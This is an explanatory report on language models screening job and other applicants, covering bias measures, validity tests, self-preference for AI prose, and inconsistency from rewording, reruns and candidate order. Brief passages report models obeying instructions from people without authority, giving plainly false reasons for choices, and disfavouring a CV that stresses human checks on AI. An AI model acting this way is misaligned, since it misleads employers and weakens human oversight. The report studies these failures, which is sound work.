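# Language models as advisers on decisions about people: bias, consistency and oversight

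## What it means to ask a language model to assess a person

A large language model is a computer program that produces text in reply to text. Employers, lenders, schools and public bodies have begun to use them to help assess individuals, for example when deciding whom to interview, who should get a loan or which student to admit. In a simple case, a recruiter pastes a job description and a candidate's CV into a chat window and asks whether to interview the candidate. The model returns a "yes" or a "no", often with a paragraph of reasons.

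Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, ran a simplified version of this exchange many thousands of times. They instructed the model to act as a hiring manager and reply with one lowercase word and no explanation. They gave it an invented candidate's education and work history, along with the firm, job title, location and date of a real American job posting. They didn't include a description of the duties, so the model could infer what the work required only from the job title and the firm's name.

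### What the model does with the question

The prompt, the text that goes into the model, contains whatever the recruiter typed or pasted. It often also contains standing instructions from the company that built the hiring tool, which the recruiter may never see. The model splits the prompt into tokens (words or pieces of words) and calculates a score for every token that could come next. It turns the scores into probabilities, picks one token, adds it to the text and repeats the process. The model stores what it has learned about nursing or accountancy in billions of numbers, which its developers adjusted by training it to predict the next token in an enormous quantity of text.

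The picking usually involves chance, and a setting known as the sampling temperature controls how much. Suppose that only "yes" and "no" are in play, and that "yes" scores higher by a margin *d*. At temperature *T* the chance of a "yes" is

$$P(\text{yes}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-d/T}}$$

With a margin of 0.5 and a temperature of 1, the chance of a "yes" is about 62%, so roughly 38 of every 100 identical requests would return a "no". Halving the temperature raises the chance of a "yes" to 73%. At a temperature of zero, the model always picks the top-scoring token, which is why Gao and colleagues chose zero for their experiment. People using an ordinary chat window usually can't control the temperature.

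That 62% is the probability of a word, not an estimate of how likely the candidate is to do well in the job. Nothing in the procedure guarantees that the two are related.

After its first round of training, a language model only continues text, so it might follow a CV with another CV. Developers therefore add post-training, in which they demonstrate or reward the replies they want. This shapes how the model follows instructions and behaves, and it can also change the model's assessments of people. Gao and colleagues suspect that changes in post-training explain why models from different years lean in different directions on race, though their experiment does not isolate the cause.

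### Facts, predictions and evaluations

A language model may give the wrong answer when asked whether a nurse holds a current licence, but the error is easy to show because anyone with access to the register can check.

When a lender considers a loan application, nobody knows whether the applicant will repay. In a few years the lender will know, but only for the people who got a loan. It won't learn whether the rejected applicants would have repaid, so even a prediction with a clear outcome can be checked only against an unrepresentative sample of applicants.

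It is harder still to judge which of two candidates would make the better colleague, because no later event settles the question. The employer sees only how the person it hired turns out. A good performance review is another person's judgment, and long service may reflect the pay or a lack of other offers. This is an evaluative decision, meaning one that depends on judging someone's merit, need, character or suitability and not only on establishing a fact. Often the criterion is also a contested standard, meaning that informed people disagree about what "merit", for example, covers or how much it should count.

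For an experiment on employers in their 2004 paper *Are Emily and Greg More Employable Than Lakisha and Jamal?*, the economists Bertrand and Mullainathan sorted real CVs into stronger and weaker groups by work experience, career profile, gaps in employment and skills. They called the sorting "admittedly subjective". Employers responded more often to the CVs rated stronger. This shows that employers and researchers shared some idea of a good CV, but not that the idea was right.

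Validity is the degree to which a model's verdicts track the qualities they are supposed to measure. Consistency means giving the same verdict on the same person when nothing relevant has changed. A model can be consistent without being valid, for example by rejecting everyone. But anyone can test consistency without knowing the right answer, because if the same file gets a "yes" on Monday and a "no" on Tuesday, one of the two must be wrong. The paired audit applies the same logic to two files that are identical except for one trait, such as a name.

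Most real requests combine several questions. A recruiter who asks "should we interview her?" is asking whether she meets the formal requirements, whether she would stay in the job, and whether she is better than the other applicants. The recruiter can't tell from a one-word reply which of these questions it answers.

### Who decides

Organisations can use a model's assessment of a person in very different ways. A recruiter may read it as a second opinion and then make up her own mind. Software may use the model's scores to sort 400 applications, of which she opens the first 30. Or a score below some threshold may trigger a rejection email that no person looks at. In the second case, the ranking in practice eliminates the applicant in 350th place, though it is easy to mistake for mere advice because the recruiter still makes every offer. Roy, Majumdar and Deb (2026) argue in *Can AI Judge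 You?* that, even where recruiters keep formal authority, screening systems in general influence which applications get attention and how each candidate comes across before anyone reviews the file.

To tell which arrangement is in force, one has to look at how the output is used, because its form doesn't show this. Roy and colleagues note that a "yes" or "no" may still need a manager's approval. A detailed assessment of each qualification may feed straight into an automatic selection rule.

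They also separate interpreting evidence from changing the rule. Say a hospital requires five years of experience in managing a ward, and a candidate writes that she "led a team of twelve on a surgical unit" from 2018 to 2024. Someone has to judge whether that counts, and an organisation might want a language model for this kind of flexible reading. Accepting a candidate with three years would change the rule, which an ordinary human recruiter may have no right to do without an administrator's permission. With a model, the rule, the recruiter's request and the candidate's own words all arrive as text in the prompt, and the model has to distinguish how much authority each has.

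### Two meanings of bias

Researchers use "bias" in two senses, which causes much confusion. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026), which tested models on hiring, loan and university admission files, uses it descriptively, for any systematic shift in decisions caused by the presence or absence of some attribute. In the everyday sense, bias means unfair treatment. Spanish fluency was one attribute that shifted decisions in the paper's hiring test. A preference for Spanish speakers may be sensible when hiring a receptionist in Miami, but it would be odd for a warehouse job in Leeds. An experiment can establish that a shift exists, but calling it unfair requires a further argument about what the job needs and what the law allows.

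Unfairness takes more than one form. One is unequal treatment of an individual, as when the same file gets a different verdict under a different name. American law calls this disparate treatment. Kline, Rose and Walters stress in *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers* (2022) that an employer has treated people differently if an applicant's perceived race or sex influenced the decision to contact them, whatever the employer's motive.

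Unequal outcomes are differences between groups, and they can arise even when every individual faces the same rule. An employer who requires five unbroken years of employment from every applicant will probably turn away more mothers than fathers. Better prediction does not solve this problem either. Gao and colleagues cite work by the economist Andreas Fuster and others on credit markets, where machine learning made predictions more accurate but also widened the disparities between racial groups, because the gains from accuracy were unevenly distributed.

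Studies in this area often use two measures. The callback gap is the difference, in percentage points, between the rates at which two groups are recommended for the next stage. The impact ratio divides one group's selection rate by that of the most-selected group. The same data can look quite different depending on the measure, as the experiments on human employers show.

### How people do at the same task

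Between July 2001 and May 2002, Bertrand and Mullainathan sent nearly 5,000 invented CVs in response to more than 1,300 newspaper advertisements for jobs in sales, clerical work, administration and customer service in Boston and Chicago. They randomly gave half the CVs distinctively White names (Emily Walsh, Greg Baker) and half distinctively African-American names (Lakisha Washington, Jamal Jones), so any link between name and CV quality was due to chance. CVs with White names received callbacks 9.65% of the time, compared with 6.45% for those with Black names. A White name increased callbacks about as much as eight extra years of experience. A stronger CV also helped Black applicants less, raising their callback rate from 6.2% to 6.7%, compared with a rise from 8.5% to 10.8% for White applicants.

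For individual advertisements, about 88% of employers treated the two groups equally, nearly always by calling nobody back. White applicants got more callbacks for 8.4% of the advertisements and Black applicants for 3.5%. Any single employer's record would have revealed very little, and the gap was visible only in the large sample.

Kline and colleagues repeated the exercise on a far larger scale. They sent more than 83,000 applications for entry-level jobs to 108 of the largest American companies, sampling up to 125 jobs at each to measure individual firms. Employers contacted 24% of the applicants within 30 days, and distinctively Black names lowered the chance of contact by 2.1 percentage points, compared with 3.2 points in the earlier experiment. The impact ratios are further apart, at roughly 0.67 in the first experiment and 0.92 in the second, because many more applicants of both groups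 heard back in the second. They warn that very large employers may be less biased than others, so the comparison is poor evidence of change over time.

Their more useful result is that discrimination varied between firms. The fifth of companies with the largest racial gaps accounted for nearly half of all the contacts that Black applicants lost. The average gender gap was close to zero, but some firms favoured men and others favoured women, with a standard deviation between companies of 2.7 percentage points. There is therefore no single human standard to compare a model with. A mildly biased model could reduce discrimination if it replaced the recruiters at one of the worst firms, but it would introduce discrimination at a neutral one.

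Both experiments signalled race only through names and measured only the first contact, not job offers or pay. They did not measure whether employers picked the better applicants, so they provide no evidence on validity.

A separate line of research examines how much people differ when they judge the same case. Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein called this unwanted variation "noise" in their 2021 book, *Noise*. Their evidence is strongest for criminal sentencing. In a 1977 survey recounted in Econlib's review of the book, the sentences that 47 judges recommended for one burglary ranged from thirty days to five years. In a 1981 study described in a UChicago News interview with Sunstein, 200 judges considered the same 16 hypothetical cases and agreed unanimously on a prison term in three. *Noise* extends the argument to hiring and performance reviews, though recruiters may vary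 more or less than judges do.

In *Noise*, a summary of the book, Sibony and Sunstein trace the variation to three sources. Some judges are harsher than others overall (level noise). The same judge differs from day to day with mood and fatigue (occasion noise). Judges also rank the same cases differently, because one responds more to a vulnerable victim and another to a repeat offence (pattern noise). Pattern noise is the largest of the three in many settings.

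Where a true value exists, bias and noise add up in a simple way:

$$\text{mean squared error} = \text{bias}^2 + \text{noise}^2$$

Here bias is the average error and noise is the standard deviation of the judgments. Estimates that are all two points too high have the same mean squared error as estimates that scatter around the truth with a standard deviation of two. Evaluative decisions have no available true value to compare against, so we can measure their noise but not their bias, just as we can see that shots are widely spread without knowing where the bullseye was.

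Sibony and Sunstein offer algorithms as one remedy for noise, reasoning that the same inputs should produce the same outputs. That holds for a fixed scoring formula, but a language model that samples its words at a temperature above zero can give different answers to the same input, which is close to occasion noise. Replacing fifty recruiters with a single model removes the differences between the recruiters, but any bias the model has then affects every applicant.

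### How common the practice is

Published figures mostly measure business use of AI in general, not advice on individual people, and they vary widely. In a survey by McKinsey, a consultancy that sells advice on adopting AI, 88% of respondents in 2025 reported regular use of AI in at least one business function, as cited by Roy and colleagues. *Global Evidence on Business Use of AI*, a digest from the National Bureau of Economic Research, an American research organisation, puts adoption at roughly 70% of firms in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, by Bonney, Breaux and colleagues (2026), reports a figure of 18% of American firms for the winter of 2025–26, based on the US Census Bureau's survey. The firms' own plans pointed to about 22% within six months. Much of the difference between these figures probably comes from which firms answered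 and what they were asked.

The Census survey is the most useful of them here, with about 117,000 responding businesses, although only around one in ten of those approached replied. It asks about 15 business functions, and *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (Grundy and Breaux, 2026) lists human resources among them. Firms that had adopted AI used it most often in sales and marketing (52%), strategy (45%) and IT (41%). Human resources was not in the top three, so at most 41% of the 18% of firms that had adopted AI used it there, or about 7% of all American firms that winter.

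That ceiling understates how many applicants the practice could affect. Large firms are more likely to adopt AI, so weighting by employment raises the overall figure from 18% to 32%. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* also documents workers who use AI for their own tasks in firms that have not formally adopted it, and these may well include recruiters who use a chatbot.

Surveys of people who hire are more directly relevant. *AI Skills Improve Job Prospects* (Stephany, Teutloff and Leone, 2026) surveyed 1,725 people with hiring experience, nearly all in Britain and the United States, in August and September 2025. About 36% used AI tools for human-resources purposes every week or every day, and 26% never did. The question gave sourcing platforms and automated candidate scoring as examples, so it covered much more than language models. The respondents came from an online panel, and Microsoft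 funded the work. *AI-Augmented Human Resource Management?* (2026) reports that partly or fully automated candidate screening is among the most common uses of AI in German human-resources departments, though more than a fifth of respondents said their department used no AI tools.

*How Organizations Use AI* (Chatterji, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) reports, from OpenAI's own records, that the amount of text ChatGPT produced for corporate customers rose about sevenfold between June 2025 and March 2026. The most common tasks were writing, communication and summarising information. A request to summarise a CV and say whether the person deserves an interview could fall under any of them.

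## How a file becomes a recommendation, and whether better candidates win

*On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues, 2026) divides the screening of applicants into five steps. Software parses the documents, converts them into a form it can compare, scores each applicant and draws up a shortlist. A recruiter makes the final decision.

### From document to shortlist

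Parsing means extracting the facts from a CV, which columns, tables and graphics can make difficult. If the software reads a two-column CV straight across, it can attach the dates of one job to the title of another, and no later step can correct the error without the original file. In *Competence-Preserving Resume Perturbations Expose Presentation Sensitivity in LLM Screening*, Chen and Xiao (2026) tested how much such errors matter. They invented 102 candidates for 17 occupations and produced five versions of each CV with the same facts, one of which imitated the jumbled text that extraction software can produce. The model Qwen2.5-7B scored every CV separately. When it scored the jumbled versions, 47% of the comparisons between two candidates came out differently. Qwen2.5-7B is a small model, and larger ones may handle jumbled text better.

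The software then has to compare the CV with the job description. Older systems count the words that the two share and give rare words more weight. A recruiter can see exactly which words matched, but an applicant who "ran the night shift" gets no credit towards "supervisory experience". Newer systems convert each text into an embedding, a long list of numbers that comes out similar for texts with similar meanings. A common way to compare the list *a* for the CV with the list *b* for the job is cosine similarity:

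$$\cos(a,b) = \frac{a \cdot b}{\lVert a \rVert \, \lVert b \rVert}$$

The result is 1 when the two lists point in the same direction and close to 0 when the texts have little in common. It measures whether two documents cover similar topics, which isn't quite the same as whether the applicant is qualified. Someone who writes that they hope to learn bookkeeping may score high against an advertisement for a bookkeeper.

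A recruiter can give a large language model both documents in one request, and the model extracts the facts, compares them and gives a verdict. Punzi and colleagues point out that this makes the process much harder to audit. If the model rejects a nurse who holds the right licence, the employer can't easily tell whether the model failed to extract the licence or extracted it and gave it too little weight.

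Whether the employer then shortlists a fixed number of applicants or everyone above a threshold, the verdicts must separate applicants just above the cutoff from those just below it. How well they do this depends partly on the kind of verdict the employer asks for. Large differences between the best and worst applicants hardly matter.

### Six forms of verdict

If the model answers yes or no, the recruiter learns whether it would pass the applicant, but not how close the decision was. A grade from 1 to 5 separates strong applicants from weak ones, though half the applicants may get a 4. A score out of 100 gives a finer order, but the recruiter can't see what the points are for or which score is good enough. With a rubric, the model marks each requirement as present, absent or unclear. The recruiter can check every mark against the CV, but someone still has to decide how much each requirement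 should count. The model can also compare applicants, either by picking the stronger of two CVs or by ranking a whole group. This produces an order directly, but the applicant ranked first may still be unqualified.

Roy and colleagues compared all six forms on the same material. They took 14 job descriptions from the Indian labour market, in information technology, law, hospital management, medicine and education, and had GPT-5.6 write a CV for each that met only the required qualifications. Then they removed one to three of those qualifications, or added one to three that the employer preferred but didn't require. Counting every combination, this made 15 versions per job and 210 CVs in all. Four open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, assessed each CV 20 times.

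The table shows, for each of three changes, the percentage of the 14 jobs in which the average verdict moved the right way, which means down when requirements were removed and up when preferred qualifications were added.

| Model | Three required removed: yes/no | Grade | Score | Three preferred added: yes/no | Grade | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax-M3 | 36 | 71 | 93 | 14 | 21 | 100 |
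| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 86 | 100 | 100 | 29 | 71 | 100 |
| Nemotron-3-Ultra | 14 | 71 | 100 | 0 | 14 | 64 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 79 | 93 | 100 | 0 | 29 | 100 |

Scores did best by a wide margin, though the test favors them. A score passes if its average moves in the right direction by even a fraction of a point, which would happen about half the time from random variation alone. With one preferred qualification added, Nemotron's score rose for 8 of the 14 jobs, about the number expected by chance.

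The yes-or-no verdicts had less room to change, because a model that already shortlists the basic CV every time can't register an improvement. An employer who only wants to know who is qualified may not mind. The results when qualifications were removed are more worrying. In 12 of the 14 jobs, Nemotron shortlisted applicants who lacked three stated requirements as often as fully qualified ones. For a backend software engineer job, MiniMax's average score fell from 72 to 59.5 when three requirements were missing, so the model was responding to the loss, but it still answered "shortlist" every time.

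The rubric lists each qualification by name, so scoring with it should have exposed these gaps. All four models reliably detected the added qualifications, but when a required one was missing, DeepSeek detected the omission 87% of the time and MiniMax only 26%. A model may infer a skill from the rest of the CV, as a human reader might, but then the rubric mark no longer shows what the applicant wrote.

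An employer who sorts applicants by a language model's score is relying on the model's weighting of the job requirements, which the employer did not choose. Roy and colleagues estimated how much each missing requirement changed an applicant's score. For the same backend job, GPT-OSS took off about 20 points for missing database skills and fewer than 4 for missing experience of automated testing, although the employer required both. DeepSeek's score rose by 2 points when the testing experience was missing. Across all jobs and models, the three requirements had clearly unequal effects on the score in 39 of 56 cases.

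A given score also means different things from one model to the next. Roy and colleagues looked for the cut-off that best matched each model's own yes-or-no answers. It was 53 for MiniMax, 56 for Nemotron and 73 for the other two, so an applicant with a 60 would pass under two models and fail under two. Similarly, *Scoring Grant Applications with Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models tend to give research proposals higher marks than experts do, so the study relies only on how the marks rank the proposals.

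When comparing four CVs, the models picked the strongest one more often than any other, but the order of the CVs also affected their choice. Separately, Roy and colleagues found that models often obeyed instructions from people with no authority to give them, and that explicit permission rules made this much rarer.

### Why agreement with recruiters is a weak test

All these results assume that the researchers know which CV is better. To check this, Roy and colleagues collected 186 judgments from experts in the relevant fields, using a form that highlighted the differences between the CVs. About 80% of the judgments matched the intended order. In the rest, the experts saw no difference or preferred the supposedly weaker CV.

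Many studies treat human judgments as the right answers. *AI Hiring with LLMs* (2025) compared a model's scores with those of human-resources staff, found averages of 7.76 and 7.68, and took this as a sign of high agreement. But the averages could be just as close if the model had given its highest scores to the people the staff rated lowest.

It is better to compare individual judgments, as *Building Interpretable Feature Representations for Resume-Vacancy Matching by Distilling Production LLM Signals* (2026) does for a screening system in commercial use. An OpenAI model agreed with recruiters on 924 of 927 recorded assessments (99.7%), such as whether an applicant's seniority suited the job. The paper doesn't call this a measure of accuracy, because recruiters had given feedback only on selected candidates and features, and the study had no independent, blinded judgments for comparison.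 If recruiters saw the model's answer before recording their own, they may sometimes have deferred to it.

Even blinded recruiters' choices would be a doubtful standard for judging a model. Castleman, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening*, object that human decision-makers also make invalid choices and have biases. A model that perfectly imitated the employers in Bertrand and Mullainathan's experiment would favour applicants with white-sounding names, such as Emily, over equally qualified applicants with Black-sounding names, such as Lakisha. Past hires are no better as a standard, because they show only whom an employer chose, who may not have been the best candidate.

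Low agreement between models and human reviewers is just as hard to interpret. In *Can Large Language Models Evaluate Grant Proposal Quality?* (2026), the models' scores had an average correlation of 0.22 with the reviewers' scores and 0.34 with each other, where 1 would mean identical rankings. The models may all miss something the reviewers notice, or the reviewers may disagree so much among themselves that nobody could match them closely.

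### Pairs in which one candidate is better by construction

Castleman and colleagues avoid human ratings by building pairs of CVs in which the right choice follows from the job description. Roy and colleagues later adapted their method. Write *R(c)* for the set of job-relevant qualifications on CV *c*. Two rules then define a valid choice:

$$R(c) \supsetneq R(c') \;\Rightarrow\; c \succ c' \qquad\qquad R(c) = R(c') \;\Rightarrow\; c \sim c'$$

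Under the first rule, a candidate who has every qualification the other has, plus at least one more relevant one, should win. Under the second, a valid screener should decline to choose between candidates with the same relevant qualifications. If one accountant has audit experience and the other speaks German, and the job calls for both, neither rule applies, so the test excludes the pair.

The team collected 186 real job advertisements and had two models, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4, write CVs to match. To make the unequal pairs, they removed one to three required qualifications from a CV or added one to three preferred ones. For the equal pairs, they reworded a CV and gave the two versions different signals of race and gender. Nine models then judged the pairs and were allowed to abstain.

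When the two candidates differed by three qualifications, five of the nine models chose correctly at least 95% of the time. Pairs that differed by only one qualification were much harder. Claude Sonnet 4 was right in 87% of the pairs written by Claude and 93% of those written by Gemini, and GPT-5 in 83% and 90%. GPT-4o-mini was right in 50% and 59%, and Llama 3.3 70B in 44% and 50%. The single-qualification pairs are probably the more realistic test, because in a large pool many applicants near the cut-off will be nearly alike.

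For the typical model, 93% of errors came from declining to choose and the other 7% from picking the weaker candidate. Llama 3.1 8B, the smallest model, was the exception; it picked the weaker candidate in 65% of its errors. The harm from an abstention depends on what happens next. If the pair goes to a recruiter, the recruiter loses a few minutes, but many screening tools don't allow the model to abstain.

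A model can be good at finding the better candidate and still pick a winner when two candidates are equally qualified. On CVs for software engineers, Gemma 3 12B picked the better candidate in 96% of unequal pairs, among the best results, but it also picked a winner in 63% of equal pairs. Llama 3.3 70B correctly abstained on 96% of equal pairs but found the better candidate in only 72% of unequal ones. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro did well on both. When models did choose between equal candidates, they sometimes gave plainly false reasons, such as better formatting on a CV that looked much like the other, and they chose some demographic groups more often than others.

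Invented CVs may be tidier than real ones, so Castleman and colleagues repeated the test with anonymised CVs that people had posted on Reddit for advice. The rate of correct choices fell by 9 percentage points on average. Claude Sonnet 4 dropped from 97% to 92%, and Llama 3.3 70B from 72% to 43%, mostly because the models abstained more often. On CVs for nursing and other jobs outside computing, the average fall was 6 points.

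All nine models date from 2025 or earlier. Larger and newer models generally did better in the study, so current ones may well do better still. But in these pairs the better candidate is at least as good as the other in every respect, whereas real applicants are usually stronger in some respects and weaker in others. A high score therefore wouldn't show that a model can handle these harder choices, although a model that fails the test can't be trusted with them.

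Chen and Xiao also used candidates of known strength, but their models scored each CV separately. The best model, Llama 3.1 8B, gave the stronger candidate the higher score in 78% of pairs. Yet changes in presentation alone, such as longer wording or a polish by AI, altered 30% of its decisions, though some of the new decisions will have corrected a mistake. The wording of a CV can therefore decide many individual cases even when a model usually identifies the stronger candidate.

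### Models that prefer their own prose

Many applicants now use a language model to write the CV that another language model will read. *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring* (Xu, Li and Jiang, 2025) tested whether the choice of writer matters. The study started with 2,245 CVs that people had written before such tools became common. For each CV, a model wrote a new opening summary of ordinary length, based on the rest of the CV. The same model then saw the human summary and its own, in random order, and picked the stronger one.

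The study measures bias as the rate at which a model chose its own version minus the rate at which it chose the other. If *p* is the share of pairs in which the model preferred its own text, then

$$\text{bias} = p - (1-p) = 2p - 1$$

A model with no preference would score 0. After statistical controls for writing quality, such as length, tone and closeness to the rest of the CV, the five larger models scored between 67% and 82%, which means they chose their own text in roughly 84% to 91% of pairs. Smaller models showed less bias. Mistral-7B scored 28%, LLaMA 3.2 3B scored 12%, and the smallest model showed no bias.

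The models may prefer their own summaries because those summaries are better. The controls only partly rule this out, because software can't measure everything that makes a paragraph good. Xu and colleagues therefore asked 18 people to judge some of the pairs without telling them who wrote each summary. The three models in this check still preferred their own summaries when the judges thought the human-written ones were better. But the judges came from an online panel and weren't recruiters, so this check doesn't fully rule it out either.

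Much of the models' bias against human writers may be a preference for machine-written prose in general, and it is doubtful that they favoured their own in particular. When the rival summary came from another model, DeepSeek-V3 kept a bias of 12% to 16% towards its own text after the controls, but LLaMA 3.3 70B showed little preference, and GPT-4o preferred DeepSeek's summaries to its own.

To test how this could affect a shortlist, Xu and colleagues simulated hiring in 24 occupations. In each round, five candidates entered twice, once with the human summary and once with the model's, and the model shortlisted four of the ten versions. Versions with the model's summary were 23% to 60% more likely to be shortlisted than those with the human one, with the largest gaps in business jobs such as sales and accounting.

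The main experiment probably overstates the effect on a full application, because the model saw only two short summaries of the same person. *AI evaluators favor job applications written by certain AI models* (Pagan, Ebling and colleagues, 2026) describes a larger test in which eleven models wrote cover letters for 500 candidate-job pairings, and nine of them scored the applications from 1 to 10. When the scoring model saw only the letter, the highest-rated writing model gained 0.45 points over the average. When it also saw the CV, the largest advantage fell to 0.12. The strongest self-preference with the CV included was 0.22 points, and Claude Haiku 4.5 had almost none.

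Small differences can still change a shortlist. Pagan and colleagues took the 25 candidates with the best CVs for each job and gave them letters written by Llama 3.1 8B, a small free model. The other 25 got letters written by DeepSeek V3.2. This combination, the worst they found, pushed about two of the 25 stronger candidates out of the top half. Ordinary variation in the scores, which occurs even when everyone uses the same writer, displaced about two more. The comparison included no human-written letters, so it can't show what happens to applicants who don't use AI. The writer may matter because the models scoring the letters mostly gave higher marks to those that were easier to read and closer to the wording of the job advertisement.

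An applicant's opinions can also affect the recommendation. *LLM Nepotism in Organizational Governance* (2026) compared CVs that were matched except in what they said about AI. Most models preferred the others to the one that expressed professional caution and stressed the need for human checks, even for jobs that weren't centred on AI.

### Where a trained rubric already exists

The case for scoring by language model is strongest where an organisation has already written down what it is looking for and trained people to recognise it. Rubin and Grissom (2026) studied such a setting in *Leveraging Large Language Models to Assess Short Text Responses*. They asked aspiring school principals in Tennessee to choose between two teachers, one with excellent results but complaints about strict discipline, the other popular but with weaker results. Trained scorers used a detailed rubric to mark 188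 written answers, along with 124 answers to an interview question about hiring. For the choice between teachers, the scorers recorded which teacher the respondent preferred, which of six priorities the answer showed and how convincing the reasoning was. Six language models then applied the same rubric.

The study measures agreement as the share of the variation in marks that comes from real differences between the answers, rather than from differences between scorers or from chance. GPT-5, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 often agreed with the average human mark more closely than the human scorers agreed with one another. Agreement was highest on concrete items, such as which teacher the respondent preferred, and lower on the quality of the reasoning. Adding worked examples to the rubric helped the weaker models most.

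The comparison somewhat favors the models. Rubin and Grissom averaged each model's marks over ten runs and compared them with the average of the human scorers, which removes much of the random error on both sides. The figure for human agreement compares individual scorers, so it still includes that error. *Towards Scalable Measurement of Durable Skills* (2026) found a more modest result for conversations that tested conflict resolution and project management, where a model agreed with experts about as well as two experts agreed with each other. That agreement was only moderate, even after the experts had several rounds of training.

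Rubin and Grissom asked whether a model could replace the human scorers who applied their rubric, and concluded that it could. They didn't test whether high marks on the rubric pick out people who will hire good teachers. Their finding may be enough for an organisation that already has good reason to trust its rubric, since human scorers get tired and drift from the standard over hundreds of answers. Checking the model also takes fairly little human marking. For the written question, human marks on 6% to 15% of the test answers, or roughly 8 to 21 people's responses, gave an estimate of agreement within a tenth of the figure for the full set.

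## Whether the same person gets the same verdict

Rubin and Grissom ran each model ten times and averaged its marks, but a recruiter who pastes CVs into a chat window usually asks only once. She might have got a different answer if she had asked again, worded the request differently, pasted the CVs in another order, included one more applicant or added a sentence about the company.

### Asking again

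Suppose a model scores two applicants out of 100. Over many runs one averages 72 and the other 70, but on any single run each score varies around its average with a standard deviation of 3. The gap between the two scores varies more than either score does, with a standard deviation of $3\sqrt{2}$, or about 4.2, so a 2-point lead is easily lost. If the scores vary independently and follow a normal distribution, the chance that the average of *n* runs puts the two applicants in the wrong order is

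$$P(\text{wrong order}) = \Phi\!\left(-\frac{2\sqrt{n}}{3\sqrt{2}}\right)$$

where Φ(*x*) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below *x*. With one run the chance is about 32%, and with nine it falls to about 8%. Closer candidates need many more runs. If the lead were 1 point instead of 2, it would take 36 runs to get down to 8%.

"Wrong" here means only that the order differs from the model's own long-run averages, which may themselves be mistaken.

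Setting the temperature to zero makes most repeated answers identical, though *Fragile Preferences* (Yin, Vardi and Choudhary, 2025) found occasional changes even at zero in all three models tested. A zero temperature also hides close calls, because an applicant the model would barely pass gets the same consistent "yes" as one it would pass at any temperature.

Some models repeat their ratings much more consistently than others. In *Scale Collapse, Model Disagreement, and False Precision* (2026), nine models rated sample answers to ten common interview questions on a five-point scale from "No Hire" to "Strong Hire". Each model rated each answer 10 to 50 times, at a temperature of zero or the lowest available. Test-retest reliability, the share of the variation in ratings that comes from differences between answers rather than between runs, ranged from 0.16 for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 0.85 for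 GPT-5.4-pro.

A model can have low reliability even when its ratings are steady. About 77% of the 4,600 ratings were "Leaning Hire", and in 62% of the test conditions the model gave the same rating every time. GPT-5.4-mini had a reliability of only 0.34, but its average rating barely changed from one question to the next, so a little random variation outweighed the differences between answers. Such a model would give an employer fairly steady ratings that are almost useless for telling applicants apart. These figures are all rough because they come from only ten answers.

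### Rewording the request

Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, tested five recent models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, on job applications, credit applications and emergency medical cases. They chose their main statistical test before collecting any data so that they could not pick whichever result looked most striking. For the job applications, they also wrote two alternative versions of the instruction to rate an applicant from 1 to 5.

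Rewording the instruction had almost no effect on the average rating, which was 3.18 with the original and 3.20 and 3.26 with the new versions. It also had almost no effect on how the models rated Black applicants. When Vohra and Ravikiran compared the same applications under both wordings, the shift was about 0.01 points. Black applicants did score about 0.3 points lower than White applicants under one new wording, but in that part of the test the Black names happened to appear more often on weaker applications.

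The average verdict can stay the same even when many individual verdicts change, because gains for some applicants can offset losses for others. Chen and Xiao found many such changes, though they reworded the CVs rather than the recruiter's request.

Vohra and Ravikiran also had the models return their decisions through a software function, as a hiring tool might, instead of as plain text. This made no detectable difference.

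### The order of the candidates

An order effect is a change of verdict caused by the order in which the candidates appear. The largest hiring test of this is *Gender and positional biases in LLM-based hiring decisions* (Rozado, 2026). Rozado had language models write 700 CVs and 700 job descriptions for 70 occupations, then asked 22 models, mostly from 2024 and early 2025, to choose the better of two candidates for each job. One candidate had a man's name and the other a woman's. He gave each model every pair twice, swapping the names between the CVs the second time, which produced about 30,700 usable decisions.

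In Rozado's study, the models chose the candidate listed first 63.5% of the time. The preference was statistically clear in 21 of the 22 models, while the other, Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking, leaned towards the candidate listed second. The CVs were closely matched, so a clearly stronger candidate might well be chosen even when listed second. But an employer choosing among its last few finalists is also comparing closely matched candidates.

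Order also matters outside hiring. In *Fairness in AI Decisions About People*, a later study for the Manhattan Institute, an American think tank, Rozado (2026) gave 20 models 24 kinds of decision. In half of them, the chosen person gained something, such as a mortgage, asylum or an organ transplant, and the models picked the person listed first 57.2% of the time. In the other half, the chosen person lost something, for example through a layoff, an eviction or a deportation, and order had little or no effect. If the models simply tended to name whoever came first, they would have done so in both halves.

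Experiments by Yin and colleagues suggest one possible explanation. The researchers sorted CVs for four occupations, including nursing and journalism, into four levels of quality, and had three small models choose between candidates of the same level. All three models favoured the first candidate when both were strong and the second when both were weak, although the preference switched at different levels of quality. Models may respond to files that describe poor performance or unpaid rent as they do to weak CVs, but nobody has tested this directly.

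Yin and colleagues also asked whether the order of candidates only breaks ties, which would do little harm, or makes a model choose the candidate it rates lower. Suppose a model rates candidate A at 5 and candidate B at 5.1, and adds 0.2 to whoever comes first. At a temperature of zero, it picks A when A is first and B when B is first. Each wins half the time over both orders, so the model looks indifferent. Now add random variation of up to 0.4 points either way to the first candidate's rating, as a higher temperature might. A then wins 62.5% of the time when listed first, and B wins 87.5%. Over both orders, B wins 62.5% of the time, which shows the model's preference for B.

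They call a preference fragile if it shows up in this way but the order of the candidates can overturn it, and robust if the same candidate wins in both orders even at a temperature of zero. To study order without the complications of a CV, they had the models choose paint colours for a child's bedroom. At zero, order decided almost every choice. At a temperature of 1, eight of the twelve combinations of model and quality level showed a real preference between colours. They found similar cases among the CVs, including one in which a model was 1.5 times as likely to choose one candidate as the other. Order can therefore make a model recommend a candidate it would otherwise be less likely to choose.

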